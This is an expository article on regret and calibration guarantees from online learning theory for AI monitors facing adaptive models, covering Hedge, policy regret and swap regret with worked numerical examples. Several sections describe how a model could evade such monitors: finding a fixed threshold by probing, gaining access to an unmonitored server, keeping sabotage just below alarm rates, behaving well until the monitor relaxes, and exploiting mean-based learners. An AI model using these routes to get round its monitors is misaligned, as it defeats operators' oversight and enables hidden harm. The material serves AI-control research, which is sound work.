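# Regret and calibration guarantees for AI monitors facing models that adapt to them

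## The monitor and the model as players in a repeated game

An AI monitor is a program that inspects each action another AI system takes and decides whether to allow it, block it, or send it to a person for review. Developers monitor AI agents, which run commands, edit files and send messages with little supervision, because tests before release cover only a fraction of the situations an agent will meet afterwards. Online learning is the branch of machine learning theory that studies a learner that must make repeated decisions as data arrive. Its central theorems hold for every possible sequence of data, including one an opponent has chosen to do the most damage, so they are an obvious place to look for guarantees about a monitor when the monitored model may find ways to evade it.

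The theory treats monitoring as a repeated game between the monitor, which is the learner, and the monitored model, the AI system whose actions it checks. Textbooks call this second player "the adversary" or "the environment". "Adversary" here means only that the theory makes no assumptions about how the model behaves, and it implies nothing about the model's motives.

### One round, a million times

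A round consists of one action by the monitored model and the monitor's decision on it. The model acts first, for instance by issuing a command to delete a directory. The monitor then computes a suspicion score for the action and compares it with an alarm threshold. If the score is below the threshold, the action goes through. Otherwise the monitor raises an alarm, and the action is reviewed or blocked. The round ends with a loss, which may come from harm the monitor let through, a harmless action it blocked, or the reviewer's time.

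Suppose a model takes 1,000,000 actions in a year and 100 of them are harmful. The monitor can set its threshold at any of 10 levels, from the strictest, which flags every action, to the laxest, which flags none. A missed harmful action counts as a loss of 1 unit, the largest loss possible in a round. Each alarm counts as a loss of 0.01 units for review and delay, and always stops any harm. Over the year, the laxest threshold loses 100 units and the strictest loses 10,000. A threshold in between that flags 1,000 actions, including 80 of the harmful ones, loses 10 units on alarms and 20 on misses, for a total of 30. Nobody knows at the start of the year which level will turn out best, so the monitor has to learn this as it goes.

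### Regret and the two kinds of adversary

A comparator is a fixed rule against which to measure the monitor in hindsight. The example has ten, each of the form "use this threshold all year". External regret is the monitor's total loss minus the total loss of the best comparator on the same realised history:

$$R_T = \big[\ell_1(a_1) + \dots + \ell_T(a_T)\big] - \min_a \big[\ell_1(a) + \dots + \ell_T(a)\big].$$

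Here $T$ is the number of rounds, $a_t$ is the threshold used in round $t$, and $\ell_t(a)$ is the loss that threshold $a$ would have incurred on that round's action. If a monitor that switches between thresholds loses 75 units over a year, and the best fixed threshold would have lost 30, the monitor's regret is 45. An algorithm is "no-regret" if $R_T/T$ tends to zero as $T$ grows, the definition used in *Periodicity in Hedge-myopic system and an asymmetric NE-solving paradigm* (2024). Total regret may still grow without limit, as long as it grows more slowly than $T$. Regret only compares the monitor with the best fixed threshold. If all ten thresholds are applied to the same score, and that score stays low for some kind of sabotage, the monitor can have zero regret and miss every instance.

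An oblivious adversary fixes all its behaviour before the first round. Seldin's textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) represents this as a table of losses, with a row for each choice and a column for each round, completely filled in before play begins. An adaptive adversary can base each action on everything the learner has done so far. Slivkins's textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) gives the examples of users who change their habits after a website changes its layout, and bidders who become familiar with how a repeated auction sets its parameters.

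In *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) write the loss in round $t$ as a function $f_t(x_1,\dots,x_t)$ of all the learner's choices so far, and call the adversary oblivious if $f_t$ depends only on $x_t$. When the adversary is adaptive, external regret takes the comparator's loss in round $t$ to be $f_t(x_1,\dots,x_{t-1},y)$, the loss of a monitor that secretly applies threshold $y$ while the model keeps reacting to the thresholds the real monitor applied. Nobody could run such a monitor, so Arora and colleagues proposed policy regret, which accounts for how the adversary would have behaved if the comparator had been in place from the start. External regret is still the natural place to start, because a very simple algorithm controls it and the bound holds against an adaptive opponent.

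### The Hedge algorithm

That algorithm is Hedge, also known as multiplicative weights. Slivkins credits it to 1990s work by Littlestone and Warmuth and by Freund and Schapire. For a monitor with $N$ thresholds, it runs as follows.

1. Give every threshold a weight of 1.
2. When the model acts, draw a threshold at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and apply it to the action.
3. On learning whether the action was harmful, work out the loss $\ell$ that each of the $N$ thresholds would have incurred, including those not in use.
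4. Multiply each threshold's weight by $e^{-\eta \ell}$, where the learning rate $\eta$ is a small positive number, and go to the next round.

The random draw is essential because an adversary can compute a deterministic algorithm's next choice in advance. Slivkins notes that for any deterministic algorithm with $N$ options, some oblivious adversary inflicts the full loss in every round, even though the best option loses in at most $1/N$ of the rounds. Similarly, a model that can predict a monitor's next threshold can keep its harmful action just below it.

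The proof that Hedge has small regret tracks one quantity, the total weight $W_t$ of all thresholds after round $t$. It starts at $W_0 = N$. At the end it is at least as large as the weight of the best threshold alone, so $W_T \ge e^{-\eta L^*}$, where $L^*$ is the best threshold's total loss. In between, each round multiplies the total by the average of $e^{-\eta \ell}$ over Hedge's own random draw. Hoeffding's lemma, an inequality for random quantities confined to an interval, caps that average at $e^{-\eta \bar\ell_t + \eta^2/8}$, where $\bar\ell_t$ is Hedge's expected loss in the round. So whenever Hedge expects to lose a lot, the total weight must shrink a lot, and it cannot shrink below what the best threshold retains. Chaining the rounds together and taking logarithms gives

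$$L_{\text{Hedge}} - L^* \;\le\; \frac{\ln N}{\eta} + \frac{\eta T}{8}.$$

A higher learning rate reduces the first term, which comes from starting with no information, but increases the second, which comes from overreacting to single rounds. The two terms are equal at $\eta = \sqrt{8 \ln N / T}$, where the bound becomes $\sqrt{T \ln N / 2}$.

With $T = 1{,}000{,}000$ and $N = 10$, the learning rate is about 0.0043, each term in the bound is about 536 units, and the monitor's expected regret over the year is at most about 1,073 units. The bound depends on $N$ only through its logarithm, so replacing the ten thresholds with ten million candidate rules raises it only to about 2,839 units.

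The proof requires only that losses lie between 0 and 1 and that the model cannot see a round's random draw before it acts. The losses may otherwise follow a steady pattern, drift, or come from a model that has studied all of the monitor's past decisions.

### How much 1,073 units is

A monitor that never raises an alarm loses 100 units in the example, so it satisfies the guarantee by a wide margin, however good the best threshold would have been. Running for longer helps only slowly. Regret per round falls below the rate of harmful actions, one in 10,000, after about 115 million rounds, or 115 years at the example's pace.

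A better proof will not close the gap, because Seldin gives a matching lower bound. If every loss is an independent coin flip, any algorithm's expected loss is $T/2$, while the luckiest of the $N$ rows loses about $\sqrt{T \ln N/2}$ less once $T$ and $N$ are large. But coin flips are an odd model of this monitor, because they make every threshold lose a full unit in half of all rounds, whereas in the example a full unit is at stake in one round out of 10,000.

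Sharper bounds use that difference. If the best option's total loss is at most some number $U$ known in advance, Slivkins shows that a suitably tuned Hedge has expected regret below $2\sqrt{2}\cdot\sqrt{U \ln N}$, even against an adaptive adversary. With $U = 100$, that is about 43 units. *Robust Online Learning* (2026) states a similar bound and notes that only one parameter of the algorithm, the learning rate, changes. If two thresholds differ only in that one misses all 100 harmful actions and the other misses none, the bad one still has 65% of the good one's weight at the end of the year under the worst-case learning rate, but less than 1/80,000 of it under the rate tuned to $U = 100$.

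The catch is the phrase "known in advance". Since one of the ten thresholds never raises an alarm, $U = 100$ is safe as long as the model commits no more than 100 harmful acts, and that number is up to the model. AdaHedge, a variant that sets its own learning rate from the losses it has seen, avoids the assumption. Its bound, as *From Many Models, One* (2025) gives it, is

$$\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_t s_t^2 \,\ln N} + S_T\left(\tfrac{4}{3}\ln N + 2\right),$$

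where $s_t$ is the spread between the largest and smallest loss among the options in round $t$ and $S_T$ is the largest such spread. In the example the spread is at most 1 in 100 rounds and 0.01 in the rest, and the bound comes to about 27 units. If the best threshold loses 30, AdaHedge loses at most 57 in expectation, which at last rules out a monitor that does nothing. Raising the number of harmful actions to 10,000, or the price of an alarm to 0.1 units, takes the bound to about 158.

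The textbook figure of 1,073 is pessimistic for rare harms, and it would be unfair to present it as the conclusion of online learning theory about monitoring. The better figures still depend on step 3 of the algorithm, in which the monitor learns the truth about every action, including the ones it allowed.

### Why safety researchers want guarantees of this form

The case for online guarantees in AI safety goes back to Paul Christiano's essay *Online guarantees and AI control*. Christiano, an alignment researcher, wanted to make precise the assumption that an AI system "predicts well", and compared two ways to do so. Under a batch guarantee, a system that has trained on enough examples predicts a new example from the same distribution almost as well, in expectation, as the best fixed predictor in some comparison class. Under an online guarantee, the total quality of the system's predictions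 on any sequence of examples comes close to that of the best fixed predictor in the class.

Christiano considered the batch guarantee nearly impossible to use rigorously in realistic conditions, because data collected after training normally differ from the training data. The objection is stronger for a monitor, because a model that adapts to the monitor directly causes such a difference. Suppose a developer measures on last year's logs that a threshold catches 80% of harmful actions. That figure will hold next year only if next year's actions resemble last year's. An online guarantee doesn't require this resemblance, and Christiano judged it almost as easy to attain as a batch guarantee.

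Regret guarantees are weaker without the assumption that losses come from a fixed distribution. Under that assumption, if one option is better than the rest by a clear margin, an algorithm that always picks the best performer so far has regret that stops growing with time, a result Seldin sets as an exercise. Against an adversary, regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ is unavoidable in the worst case.

Christiano also wrote that the online guarantee does not describe an algorithm's actual performance very well. On its own, he wrote, it is probably not enough for most uses in AI control, since a system could meet it and still save its errors for the decisions that matter.

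His later post *Low stakes alignment* turns that reservation into a condition, that no small number of decisions matters much. The post is about training an AI system rather than a monitor, but the same reasoning applies. When the condition holds, developers can let a system behave badly for a while after circumstances change, retrain it on the new data, and accept the losses in between. The target is a total shortfall of order $\rho k \sqrt{T}$, where $\rho$ is the largest loss a single decision can cause and $k$ is the delay, in rounds, before new data influence the system. Christiano derives this bound from known results for convex losses and argues only heuristically that neural networks behave similarly.

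A long delay can make this bound useless. With a million rounds, $\sqrt{T}$ is 1,000, so a delay of 1,000 rounds brings $\rho k\sqrt{T}$ up to $\rho T$, the loss from getting every decision wrong. At the example's pace, 1,000 rounds take under nine hours. Ignoring constants, the bound therefore guarantees nothing over a single year for a monitor that updates once a day.

### Three ways in which a model comes to adapt

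A model can adapt to a monitor through quite different processes. The quickest happens within a deployment and requires no training. When a monitor blocks an agent's command, the agent usually receives an error message or a refusal as input, and its next attempt can take a different form. The agent reacts within a few rounds, and the effect lasts as long as it keeps a record of the block.

A model can also adapt to a monitor through training, which is slower than adapting within a session. If a developer trains or updates the model while the monitor is in place, and blocked actions fail to earn reward, training favours actions that pass. Some of those actions will be harmless, and others will be harmful but get low scores from the monitor. This can happen even if the model has no representation of the monitor. Such a model may show no response to a block within any one session, but the version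 in use in June, for example, depends on the thresholds in force from January to May. A test confined to single sessions would miss this adaptation.

Adaptation can also come from outside users. Seldin's standard example of an adversarial environment is spam filtering, in which spammers change their messages to get past the filter. People who search for prompts that get past an AI system's monitor are doing the same, and they can do it while the model's parameters stay fixed. The "adversary" in the mathematics is then the model together with everyone who writes to it. Users can share prompts that work, so the adversary's behaviour may change abruptly.

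Hedge's bound on external regret covers all three routes. Stronger guarantees often require a limit on how strongly the adversary reacts, so for them the route matters. Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World*, analyse a version of Hedge under a condition they call controlled adaptivity. In each round, the expected loss of any option may differ only slightly between possible histories, and over any stretch of rounds these differences may total at most a constant times the square root of the number of rounds. They describe such an adversary as drifting rather than vindictive. Over a million rounds, the limit is 1,000 times the constant. Gradual change through training might stay within it. A trick that spreads overnight and makes a safe kind of action harmful from then on would reach the limit in a few thousand rounds, unless the constant is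 large.

### Four questions for any guarantee

Theorems with very similar wording differ in what they compare the monitor's performance with, how outcomes are observed, what units performance is measured in, and who moves first. These differences determine how useful a theorem is to someone running a monitor.

Regret can be measured against a comparator other than the best threshold in hindsight. For the algorithm of Hu and colleagues, regret against one designated baseline grows only as the square of $\log T$, while regret against the best option stays near the usual $\sqrt{T}$ under their limit on adaptivity. An operator who already trusts a particular threshold may well care more about regret against the baseline. Christiano distinguishes guarantees that take the sequence of payoff functions as given from those that take as given how payoffs respond to the learner's choices. He considered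 the first kind typically easier to obtain and more useful for AI control, but different algorithms achieve the two kinds.

Knowing whether an action was harmful is enough to compute the loss of all ten thresholds. Hu and colleagues argue that full information is the natural model in many safety-critical fields because the losses of the options not chosen can be observed afterwards, and they cite finance, where every asset's return is public. Monitoring may not provide full information, because a reviewer establishes whether an action was harmful if it triggered an alarm but may never check an action that the monitor allowed.

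Hedge's bound scales with the range of the losses, as *From Many Models, One* makes explicit. If the worst action a model could take is 1,000 times as harmful as an ordinary harmful action, one unit of loss has to represent that worst action. The year's bound of 1,073 units is then equivalent to more than a million ordinary harmful actions.

Operators can easily get the order of moves wrong in practice. Hedge's guarantee assumes that the model commits to its action before the monitor draws a threshold, and that the monitor draws a new threshold each round. If an operator draws one threshold and keeps it all day, the model or its users can find it by trial and error and act accordingly for the rest of the day. Even with a fresh draw every round, a model whose users know that the monitor runs Hedge can work out how each possible action would change the monitor's weights, and plan accordingly.

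## When the model's behaviour depends on earlier monitoring decisions

Hedge's guarantee holds against a model that reacts to the monitor, but it can hold even when the monitor performs terribly. The guarantee compares the monitor's total loss with the comparator's total loss on the realised history. If using the comparator would have led the model to act differently, that history would not have occurred, so the comparator's total on it is not the loss it would have incurred in use.

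Arora and colleagues point out that a learner can exploit this. Suppose that using one threshold makes the model behave so badly that every threshold loses a full unit in the next round. A monitor that uses this threshold all year loses a unit in nearly every round, yet it has almost no external regret, because its own choices produced a history on which every other threshold would have lost just as much.

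With $f_t(x_1,\dots,x_t)$ again standing for the loss in round $t$, policy regret differs from external regret in one term:

$$\text{external regret} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(x_1,\dots,x_t) - \min_y \sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(x_1,\dots,x_{t-1},y),$$

$$\text{policy regret} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(x_1,\dots,x_t) - \min_y \sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(y,\dots,y).$$

In the second formula, every decision in the history is $y$. The two quantities are equal if the adversary is oblivious. If the monitor draws its thresholds at random, both quantities use expected losses.

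Policy regret is more meaningful than external regret but much harder to check. An operator who knows the truth about every action can calculate external regret from the year's logs. Those logs are not enough to calculate policy regret, which depends on what the model would have done that year under different monitoring decisions.

### One early decision that costs the whole year

Suppose the model's first action of the year creates an account on a server that the monitor does not cover. If the monitor allows this action, the model uses the account to do 1 unit of damage in every later round, whatever the monitor does. If the monitor blocks the action, the year proceeds as in the running example, where a well-chosen threshold loses 30 units.

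A monitor that starts with the laxest threshold lets the action through and loses 1,000,000 units. Its external regret is 0.99 units, because raising an alarm in the first round would have reduced that round's loss from 1 unit to 0.01, and on the realised history all ten thresholds lose the same amount in each of the other 999,999 rounds. Its policy regret is 999,970 units, measured against the threshold that would have caught the first action and lost 30 units overall.

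The example is a version of Arora and colleagues' proof that no algorithm can guarantee policy regret that grows more slowly than $T$ against an adversary with unlimited memory. For any learner, they pick a choice $y$ that it makes in the first round with some probability $p > 0$. The adversary then assigns a loss of 1 in every later round if the first choice was $y$, and 0 otherwise. The learner's expected loss is about $pT$, while making any other fixed choice in every round would give a loss of 0.

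Randomising the threshold does not help much. With ten thresholds, the monitor must choose at least one with probability 1/10 or more in the first round, so some adversary can inflict an expected policy regret of about 100,000 units over the year. Better feedback doesn't help at all, since the monitor may discover its mistake in the second round but be unable to undo it.

The proof allows the trap to sit at any threshold, including the strictest, although in practice letting an action through can give a model lasting access, whereas an alarm usually can't. An operator who knows this can start with the strictest threshold, losing 0.01 units a round, but the monitor must eventually decide whether to relax. Suppose one possible model is harmless and another gains permanent access the first time the monitor relaxes, and reviewers cannot tell the two apart until then. If the monitor first relaxes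 after $t$ rounds, its policy regret is $0.01t$ against the harmless model and about $0.99(T-t)$ against the other. Waiting 990,000 rounds minimises the larger of the two, but still leaves a regret of 9,900 units in either case, compared with the 10,000 lost by flagging every action all year. To do better, the monitor needs someone who can recognise the dangerous step beforehand, which is the idea behind algorithms that ask a mentor.

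The harm does not have to be permanent either. EXP3, a relative of Hedge, needs to see only the loss of the threshold it used. Arora and colleagues describe an adversary that copies EXP3's calculations and sets each threshold's loss equal to the probability that EXP3 will choose it. This pushes EXP3 towards choosing uniformly, so with ten thresholds it loses about a tenth of a unit per round, or roughly 100,000 units a year. Against the same adversary, the total loss of any fixed threshold grows more slowly than $T$. A model that copies its monitor in this way needs the full history of the monitor's decisions.

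### Holding each threshold for a block of rounds

Guarantees are possible again if the adversary's memory is bounded. An adversary has memory $m$ if the loss in each round depends only on the current decision and the $m$ decisions before it. Once a monitor has used one threshold for $m$ rounds, its decisions before those rounds no longer affect the loss.

Arora and colleagues turn this into an algorithm by dividing the year into blocks of $\tau$ rounds, with $\tau$ larger than $m$. At the start of each block, an ordinary algorithm such as EXP3 picks a threshold, which the monitor uses throughout the block. At the end, EXP3 updates once, using the average loss over the block. EXP3 therefore runs for only $T/\tau$ rounds over the year.

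After the first $m$ rounds of a block, the model's behaviour depends only on the threshold now in force. The losses in the rest of the block are therefore the ones the monitor would have seen if it had used this threshold since January. Only the first $m$ rounds can carry traces of earlier blocks, and they distort the comparison by at most $m$ units per block. If the underlying algorithm has external regret of at most $R(J)$ over $J$ rounds, policy regret is at most

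$$\tau R\!\left(\frac{T}{\tau}\right) + \frac{Tm}{\tau} + \tau,$$

where the last term covers an incomplete block at the end. When $R(J) = C\sqrt{J}$, the first term is $C\sqrt{T\tau}$. Longer blocks increase it, because the algorithm learns from fewer observations, and shorter blocks increase the second term. The two balance when $\tau$ is of order $T^{1/3}$, and the total is then of order $T^{2/3}$.

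Using Hedge inside the blocks would be a mistake despite its much smaller constant, even for a monitor that learns the truth about every action. Hedge needs the loss that each unused threshold would have produced over the whole block, which depends on how the model would have reacted to that threshold. The monitor cannot get this loss from labels on the actions the model did take.

For EXP3 with ten thresholds, $C$ is about 12.7. If the operator knows $m$ and sets the best block length for it, about $29m^{2/3}$ rounds, the bound for the year is roughly $103{,}000 \cdot m^{1/3}$ units. Even with a memory of one round, that is a tenth of the largest possible loss. With a memory of about 900 rounds, or eight hours at the example's pace, the bound exceeds the largest possible loss of 1,000,000 and guarantees nothing. Policy regret per round shrinks as $T^{-1/3}$, so with $m=1$ the bound would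 take about a billion years to fall below the rate of harmful actions, compared with 115 years for Hedge's worst-case bound on external regret. These figures allow for a full unit of loss in any round, which is much harsher than the running example, but the bound is still too loose to be useful in practice at this scale.

Later work has improved the details but not the rate. The algorithm in *Learning-Augmented Algorithms for MTS with Bandit Access to Multiple Predictors* (2025) has the same cube-root dependence on $m$. *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries* (2013) discusses a very mild kind of memory, in which the adversary fixes its losses in advance but adds 1 to the learner's loss whenever the learner changes its choice. *Bandits with Switching Costs* (2013) proves that this addition alone forces regret of order $T^{2/3}$, up to logarithmic factors, if the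 learner sees only the loss of the choice it made.

When the learner sees the losses of all choices, the rate for switching costs returns to $\sqrt{T}$, but this does not hold for memory in general. *Online learning with graph-structured feedback against adaptive adversaries* (Feng and Loh, 2018) shows this with an adversary that remembers one round. The main part of each loss depends on the learner's previous choice, so a table of what every option would lose now does not include the losses that would have followed a different previous choice. The paper's lower bound is $T^{2/3}/(500\log_2 T)$, which is only about 1 unit for a million rounds. It therefore settles the rate of growth but gives an operator little information about any one year.

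The block construction also conflicts with the advice to draw a fresh threshold every round, since holding one threshold for hundreds of actions gives the model time to find it. The theorem still holds because the comparator, a threshold fixed all year, is exposed to the same probing. A monitor with low policy regret does nearly as well as the best fixed threshold would if the model had all year to study it, but it may still perform poorly.

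### What counts as memory

Bounded memory is a condition on losses, so it applies to the model's environment as well as the model. A model that forgets everything after each action still violates the condition if an access key it obtained in January works in June.

The assumption is most plausible for an agent with fixed parameters whose sessions each start from a clean copy of the same environment. Then $m$ is at most the length of a session. For sessions of 50 actions, the block bound is about 379,000 units, with blocks of roughly eight sessions. If the agent can read its own old logs, including past refusals, $m$ extends back to the oldest entry. Users who share what they have learned about the monitor also carry information between sessions, even when the agent is reset.

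Limiting an agent with persistent notes to its most recent note doesn't bound its memory in the required sense, because the agent can copy the important part into each new note. Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026) prove a theorem to this effect in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*. Their opponent sends one of two signals in the first round. In the second round it either copies or reverses the learner's first move, depending on the signal, and from then on it repeats its own previous move. Each of its moves depends only on the previous round, yet the first round determines all the later ones. Since the opponent knows the learner's opening probabilities, it can choose the signal so that the learner gets the bad outcome at least half the time, while a suitable fixed strategy would always have got the good one. With losses scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the gap between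 the learner's loss and that strategy's is at least an eighth of a unit per round, or about 125,000 units over a million rounds.

Retraining has a similar effect if each version of a model starts from the previous one, because old thresholds then influence every later version. A developer could limit how long this influence lasts by always retraining from the same base model on a limited window of recent logs. But one month of logs contains about 83,000 actions, and the block bound becomes vacuous at about 900.

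Liu and colleagues replace the sharp cut-off with memory that fades exponentially. If two histories agree on the last $L$ rounds, the probability of any action may differ between them by a factor of at most $1/(1-\gamma^{L+1})$, for some constant $\gamma$ below 1. They show that some limit on the opponent's recall is necessary for sublinear regret in their setting, and call this form of it "almost necessary". This assumption is much more natural than a cut-off, but its constants can be restrictive. One of their efficient algorithms, which controls a weaker version of the regret, requires $\gamma \le 1/8$ when there are two players. With $L=0$, this means that nothing in the past may change the probability of any action by more than a factor of 8/7. Even an agent that stops issuing a blocked command after receiving an error message violates this condition.

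Applied work tends to avoid this problem by assumption. *Compliance Moral Hazard and the Backfiring Mandate* (2026), which models compliance monitoring, cites the impossibility theorem, then measures regret against a frozen adversary and assumes that each adaptation affects losses for only a limited number of periods. An operator monitoring an AI model that keeps notes or is continually retrained would have to establish that such a limit holds.

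### When low regret of one kind forces high regret of the other

An algorithm with low policy regret can still have high external regret, even though policy regret takes more into account. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) proves that for some adversaries with short memories, every sequence of choices with sublinear policy regret has linear external regret, and the reverse is also true.

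Their example translates into a monitor with a strict and a lax threshold. A strict round that follows two strict rounds costs 0.5 units. A lax round that follows two strict rounds costs nothing. If either of the previous two rounds was lax, the model does a full unit of damage, whatever the monitor does now. Ignoring the first few rounds, a million rounds give these totals:

| Monitor's behaviour | Total loss | External regret | Policy regret |
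|---|---|---|---|
| Always strict | 500,000 | 500,000 | 0 |
| Strict, strict, lax, repeated | 666,667 | 0 | 166,667 |
| Always lax | 1,000,000 | 0 | 500,000 |

Always being strict is the best the monitor can do here because strictness deters the model, yet it has the worst external regret in the table. External regret compares the monitor with one that relaxes in every round while the model still behaves as if it faced a strict monitor, so the comparator gets the benefit of deterrence without the losses that strictness causes. On any realised history, the lax threshold never loses more than the strict one and sometimes loses less, so Hedge shifts its weight towards the lax threshold and ends up near the worst total loss.

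The same thing happens in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a much older example. In the version Liu and colleagues use, two players who cooperate earn 0.6 each per round, and a player who defects against a cooperator earns 1. Two players of tit-for-tat, who start by cooperating and then copy each other's last move, cooperate in every round. Each still has external regret of 0.4 per round, because defecting every time against a fixed record of cooperation would have earned 1 per round. If regret accounts for the other player's retaliation, it is only 0.4 in total, which either player could have gained by defecting in the final round.

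The two kinds of regret differ little when both sides learn slowly. Arora and colleagues (2018) consider two players who each run a no-regret algorithm that is also stable, meaning that changing the other player's last $m$ moves barely changes what the algorithm does next. Hedge with the usual learning rate is stable. Its probabilities shift by order $1/\sqrt{T}$ each round, so changing $m$ rounds shifts them by order $m/\sqrt{T}$, which adds up to order $m\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ rounds. This sum bounds the difference between the two regrets, up to a factor that depends on the payoffs, so both grow more slowly than $T$.

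A model that changes through many small training updates might well be stable in this sense, which would help a monitor running Hedge. But the policy regret in this theorem replaces only the last $m$ decisions before each round, with $m$ small compared with $\sqrt{T}$, so below 1,000 in the example. It therefore compares what happened with what would have happened if the monitor had switched to the comparator a few hours earlier. Slow training can make little difference over those few hours and still produce a very different model by December.

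### Models that respond by a fixed rule

Most of the negative results so far involve adversaries whose behaviour can change arbitrarily from one round to the next. A model with stable aims may be more predictable. Researchers have recently studied how much a learner can achieve when the opponent responds to it by a fixed rule that the learner can discover.

Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2024), in *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries*, study this for games played in episodes, where the situation changes as the players act. An episode could be one session of an agent, and the learner's policy specifies what the monitor does in each situation. If the model has unlimited memory, linear policy regret is again unavoidable. Even if the model has bounded memory and a fixed response rule, a learner with many policies may have to try them all, because two nearly identical policies may provoke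 unrelated responses. A monitor that sets one of ten thresholds separately for six kinds of action has a million possible policies, so its regret could grow in proportion to time for the first million sessions.

To avoid this, Nguyen-Tang and Arora assume that the opponent is consistent: if two policies treat a situation the same way, the opponent behaves the same way there under both, however the policies differ elsewhere. Policy regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ is then achievable. They argue that a self-interested opponent would be consistent, but this seems doubtful for monitoring. If a model is trying to copy data out of a company and the monitor becomes strict about network requests, the model is likely to try email instead. Its behaviour with email then depends on the monitor's rule for network requests, which violates the assumption.

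*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) replaces the consistency assumption with smoothness, which requires that a small change in how the learner's policy looks to the opponent cause only a proportionally small change in the opponent's response. The learner does not need to see the full state of the game, as long as its observations over a short window reveal enough about it. Policy regret is again of order $\sqrt{T}$ up to logarithmic factors, with a matching lower bound, and the result extends to opponents whose memory is unbounded but fades geometrically.

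The algorithm resembles the block construction with blocks of varying length. It keeps a set of models of the game that fit the data so far, picks the policy that looks best under the most optimistic of them, and holds that policy for an epoch. The maximum length doubles from one epoch to the next, and an epoch ends early if the data contradict the optimistic model. Because the algorithm rarely changes policy, the opponent's memory adds only a term of order $m \log T$ for episodes of fixed length, compared with $Tm/\tau$ for the block construction. This is consistent with the $T^{2/3}$ lower bounds, because their adversaries vary the losses unpredictably over time, whereas here the rules of the game and of the response stay the same, so what the learner finds out in one epoch still holds in the next.

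Smoothness excludes an important kind of model, one whose behaviour changes abruptly at a threshold. Suppose a model attempts sabotage whenever the chance of an alarm is below 5% and never otherwise. Lowering that chance from 5.1% to 4.9% takes the model from never attempting sabotage to always attempting it. Any model that weighs the gain from an action against the risk of detection, and always picks the better option, will have such a threshold. Nguyen-Tang and Arora note that when the opponent always plays its best response to the current policy, the benchmark in policy regret becomes the learner's payoff in a Stackelberg equilibrium. This payoff per round, called the Stackelberg value, is the most the learner can get by committing to a fixed mixed strategy to which the opponent best-responds.

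## Swap regret as protection against a strategic model

The model can also be the player that commits. If the monitor learns from experience, the model or whoever writes its prompts can use this by fixing the model's mix of actions for the whole year and letting the monitor learn its best response. The model's Stackelberg value is its gain per round from the best such mix, with ties between thresholds that are equally good for the monitor broken in the model's favour.

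Suppose a monitor has only the strictest and the laxest threshold of the running example, and a model gains 1 unit from each harmful action that gets through. The monitor's loss from an alarm is a hundredth of its loss from a miss, so it does best to flag nothing as long as at most 1% of actions are harmful. A model that keeps its share of harmful actions at 1% gets 10,000 of them through in a year, and its Stackelberg value is 0.01 per action.

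*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) examines what a strategic player can gain in a repeated game against an opponent that runs a no-regret algorithm. Under a mild condition on the learner's options, the player can always get arbitrarily close to its Stackelberg value per round. It does so by playing the same well-chosen mixed strategy every round, since a learner that kept responding badly would build up regret. The harder question is whether the player can get more by changing its behaviour over time. For example, a model might behave well for months until the monitor becomes less strict, and then do harm.

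### When low external regret is enough

With two thresholds, the model gains nothing by waiting. Suppose it takes 500,000 harmless actions, on which the strictest threshold would have lost 5,000 units and the laxest none. The model then does harm in every round. The laxest threshold loses 0.99 units more per harmful action than the strictest, so their total losses are equal after about 5,050 harmful actions, and a monitor that picks the threshold with the lower total loss starts to flag everything. At that point 1% of the model's actions have been harmful, the same share it could have had by committing.

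Deng and colleagues prove that the same holds in every game where the learner has two choices. Their proof uses swap regret, which compares the monitor with a version of itself that follows a fixed replacement rule, such as "wherever you used threshold 3, use threshold 5 instead":

$$\text{swap regret} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(a_t) - \min_{\varphi} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(\varphi(a_t)).$$

Here $\varphi$ assigns a replacement to each threshold, possibly the threshold itself. External regret considers only rules that replace every threshold with the same one, so swap regret is always at least as large. With two thresholds, the only other rule that changes anything swaps them, and its gain is the sum of the gains from always using the first and always using the second. Swap regret is therefore at most twice any bound on external regret. For Hedge with two thresholds and a million rounds, the bounds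 are about 589 units for external regret and 1,177 for swap regret.

Low external regret is also enough in a constant-sum game, where the players' payoffs always add up to the same number. The monitor does nearly as well as it would with the best single response to the model's average behaviour over the year. Because a higher payoff for the monitor means a lower one for the model, the model gains nothing from the order in which it takes its actions.

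Few monitoring problems are constant-sum. Time spent on review counts as a loss for the monitor, but it is no gain for a model whose only objective is to get harmful actions through. If the model mostly tries to finish its tasks, both it and the monitor do better when harmless actions pass. Their objectives are exactly opposed only if the model aims to maximize the operator's total losses, including wasted reviews. An operator could make the problem constant-sum by counting only missed harm as a loss, but the best threshold would then flag every action.

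So a monitor that chooses only between allowing everything and blocking everything can rely on Hedge. The result does not cover a monitor that can also send actions to review, or one that chooses among ten thresholds.

### How a model can exploit Hedge

Hedge belongs to a large class of algorithms that Deng and colleagues call mean-based, which rarely pick an option whose total payoff so far is well below that of the best option. Most other standard no-regret algorithms, including EXP3, are also mean-based. Deng and colleagues use the following game to show that, with three choices, a player can sometimes get far more than its Stackelberg value from a mean-based learner. Each cell gives the model's payoff and then the monitor's, and $\delta$ is a small positive number.

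| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, $\delta$ | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The model's Stackelberg value is 0. If it commits to playing Bottom more than half the time, the monitor's best response is Mid, and the model gets −2. If it commits to playing Bottom at most half the time, it averages at most 0 whichever of the three columns the monitor plays.

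Suppose $\delta = 0.02$ and the model plays Top for 500,000 rounds, then Bottom for the next 500,000. By the middle of the year, the monitor's totals are 10,000 for Left, −500,000 for Mid and 0 for Right, so the monitor plays Left. After the model switches to Bottom, Left falls behind Right within 10,000 rounds, and the monitor switches to Right. Mid would now earn the monitor 1 unit per round, but making up its deficit of 500,000 takes the rest of the year. The model therefore collects 2 units per round for 490,000 rounds, a total of 980,000. Hedge takes a while to settle on Left at the start, which reduces the model's total to about 930,000. With a smaller $\delta$ and a longer game, the total approaches $T$.

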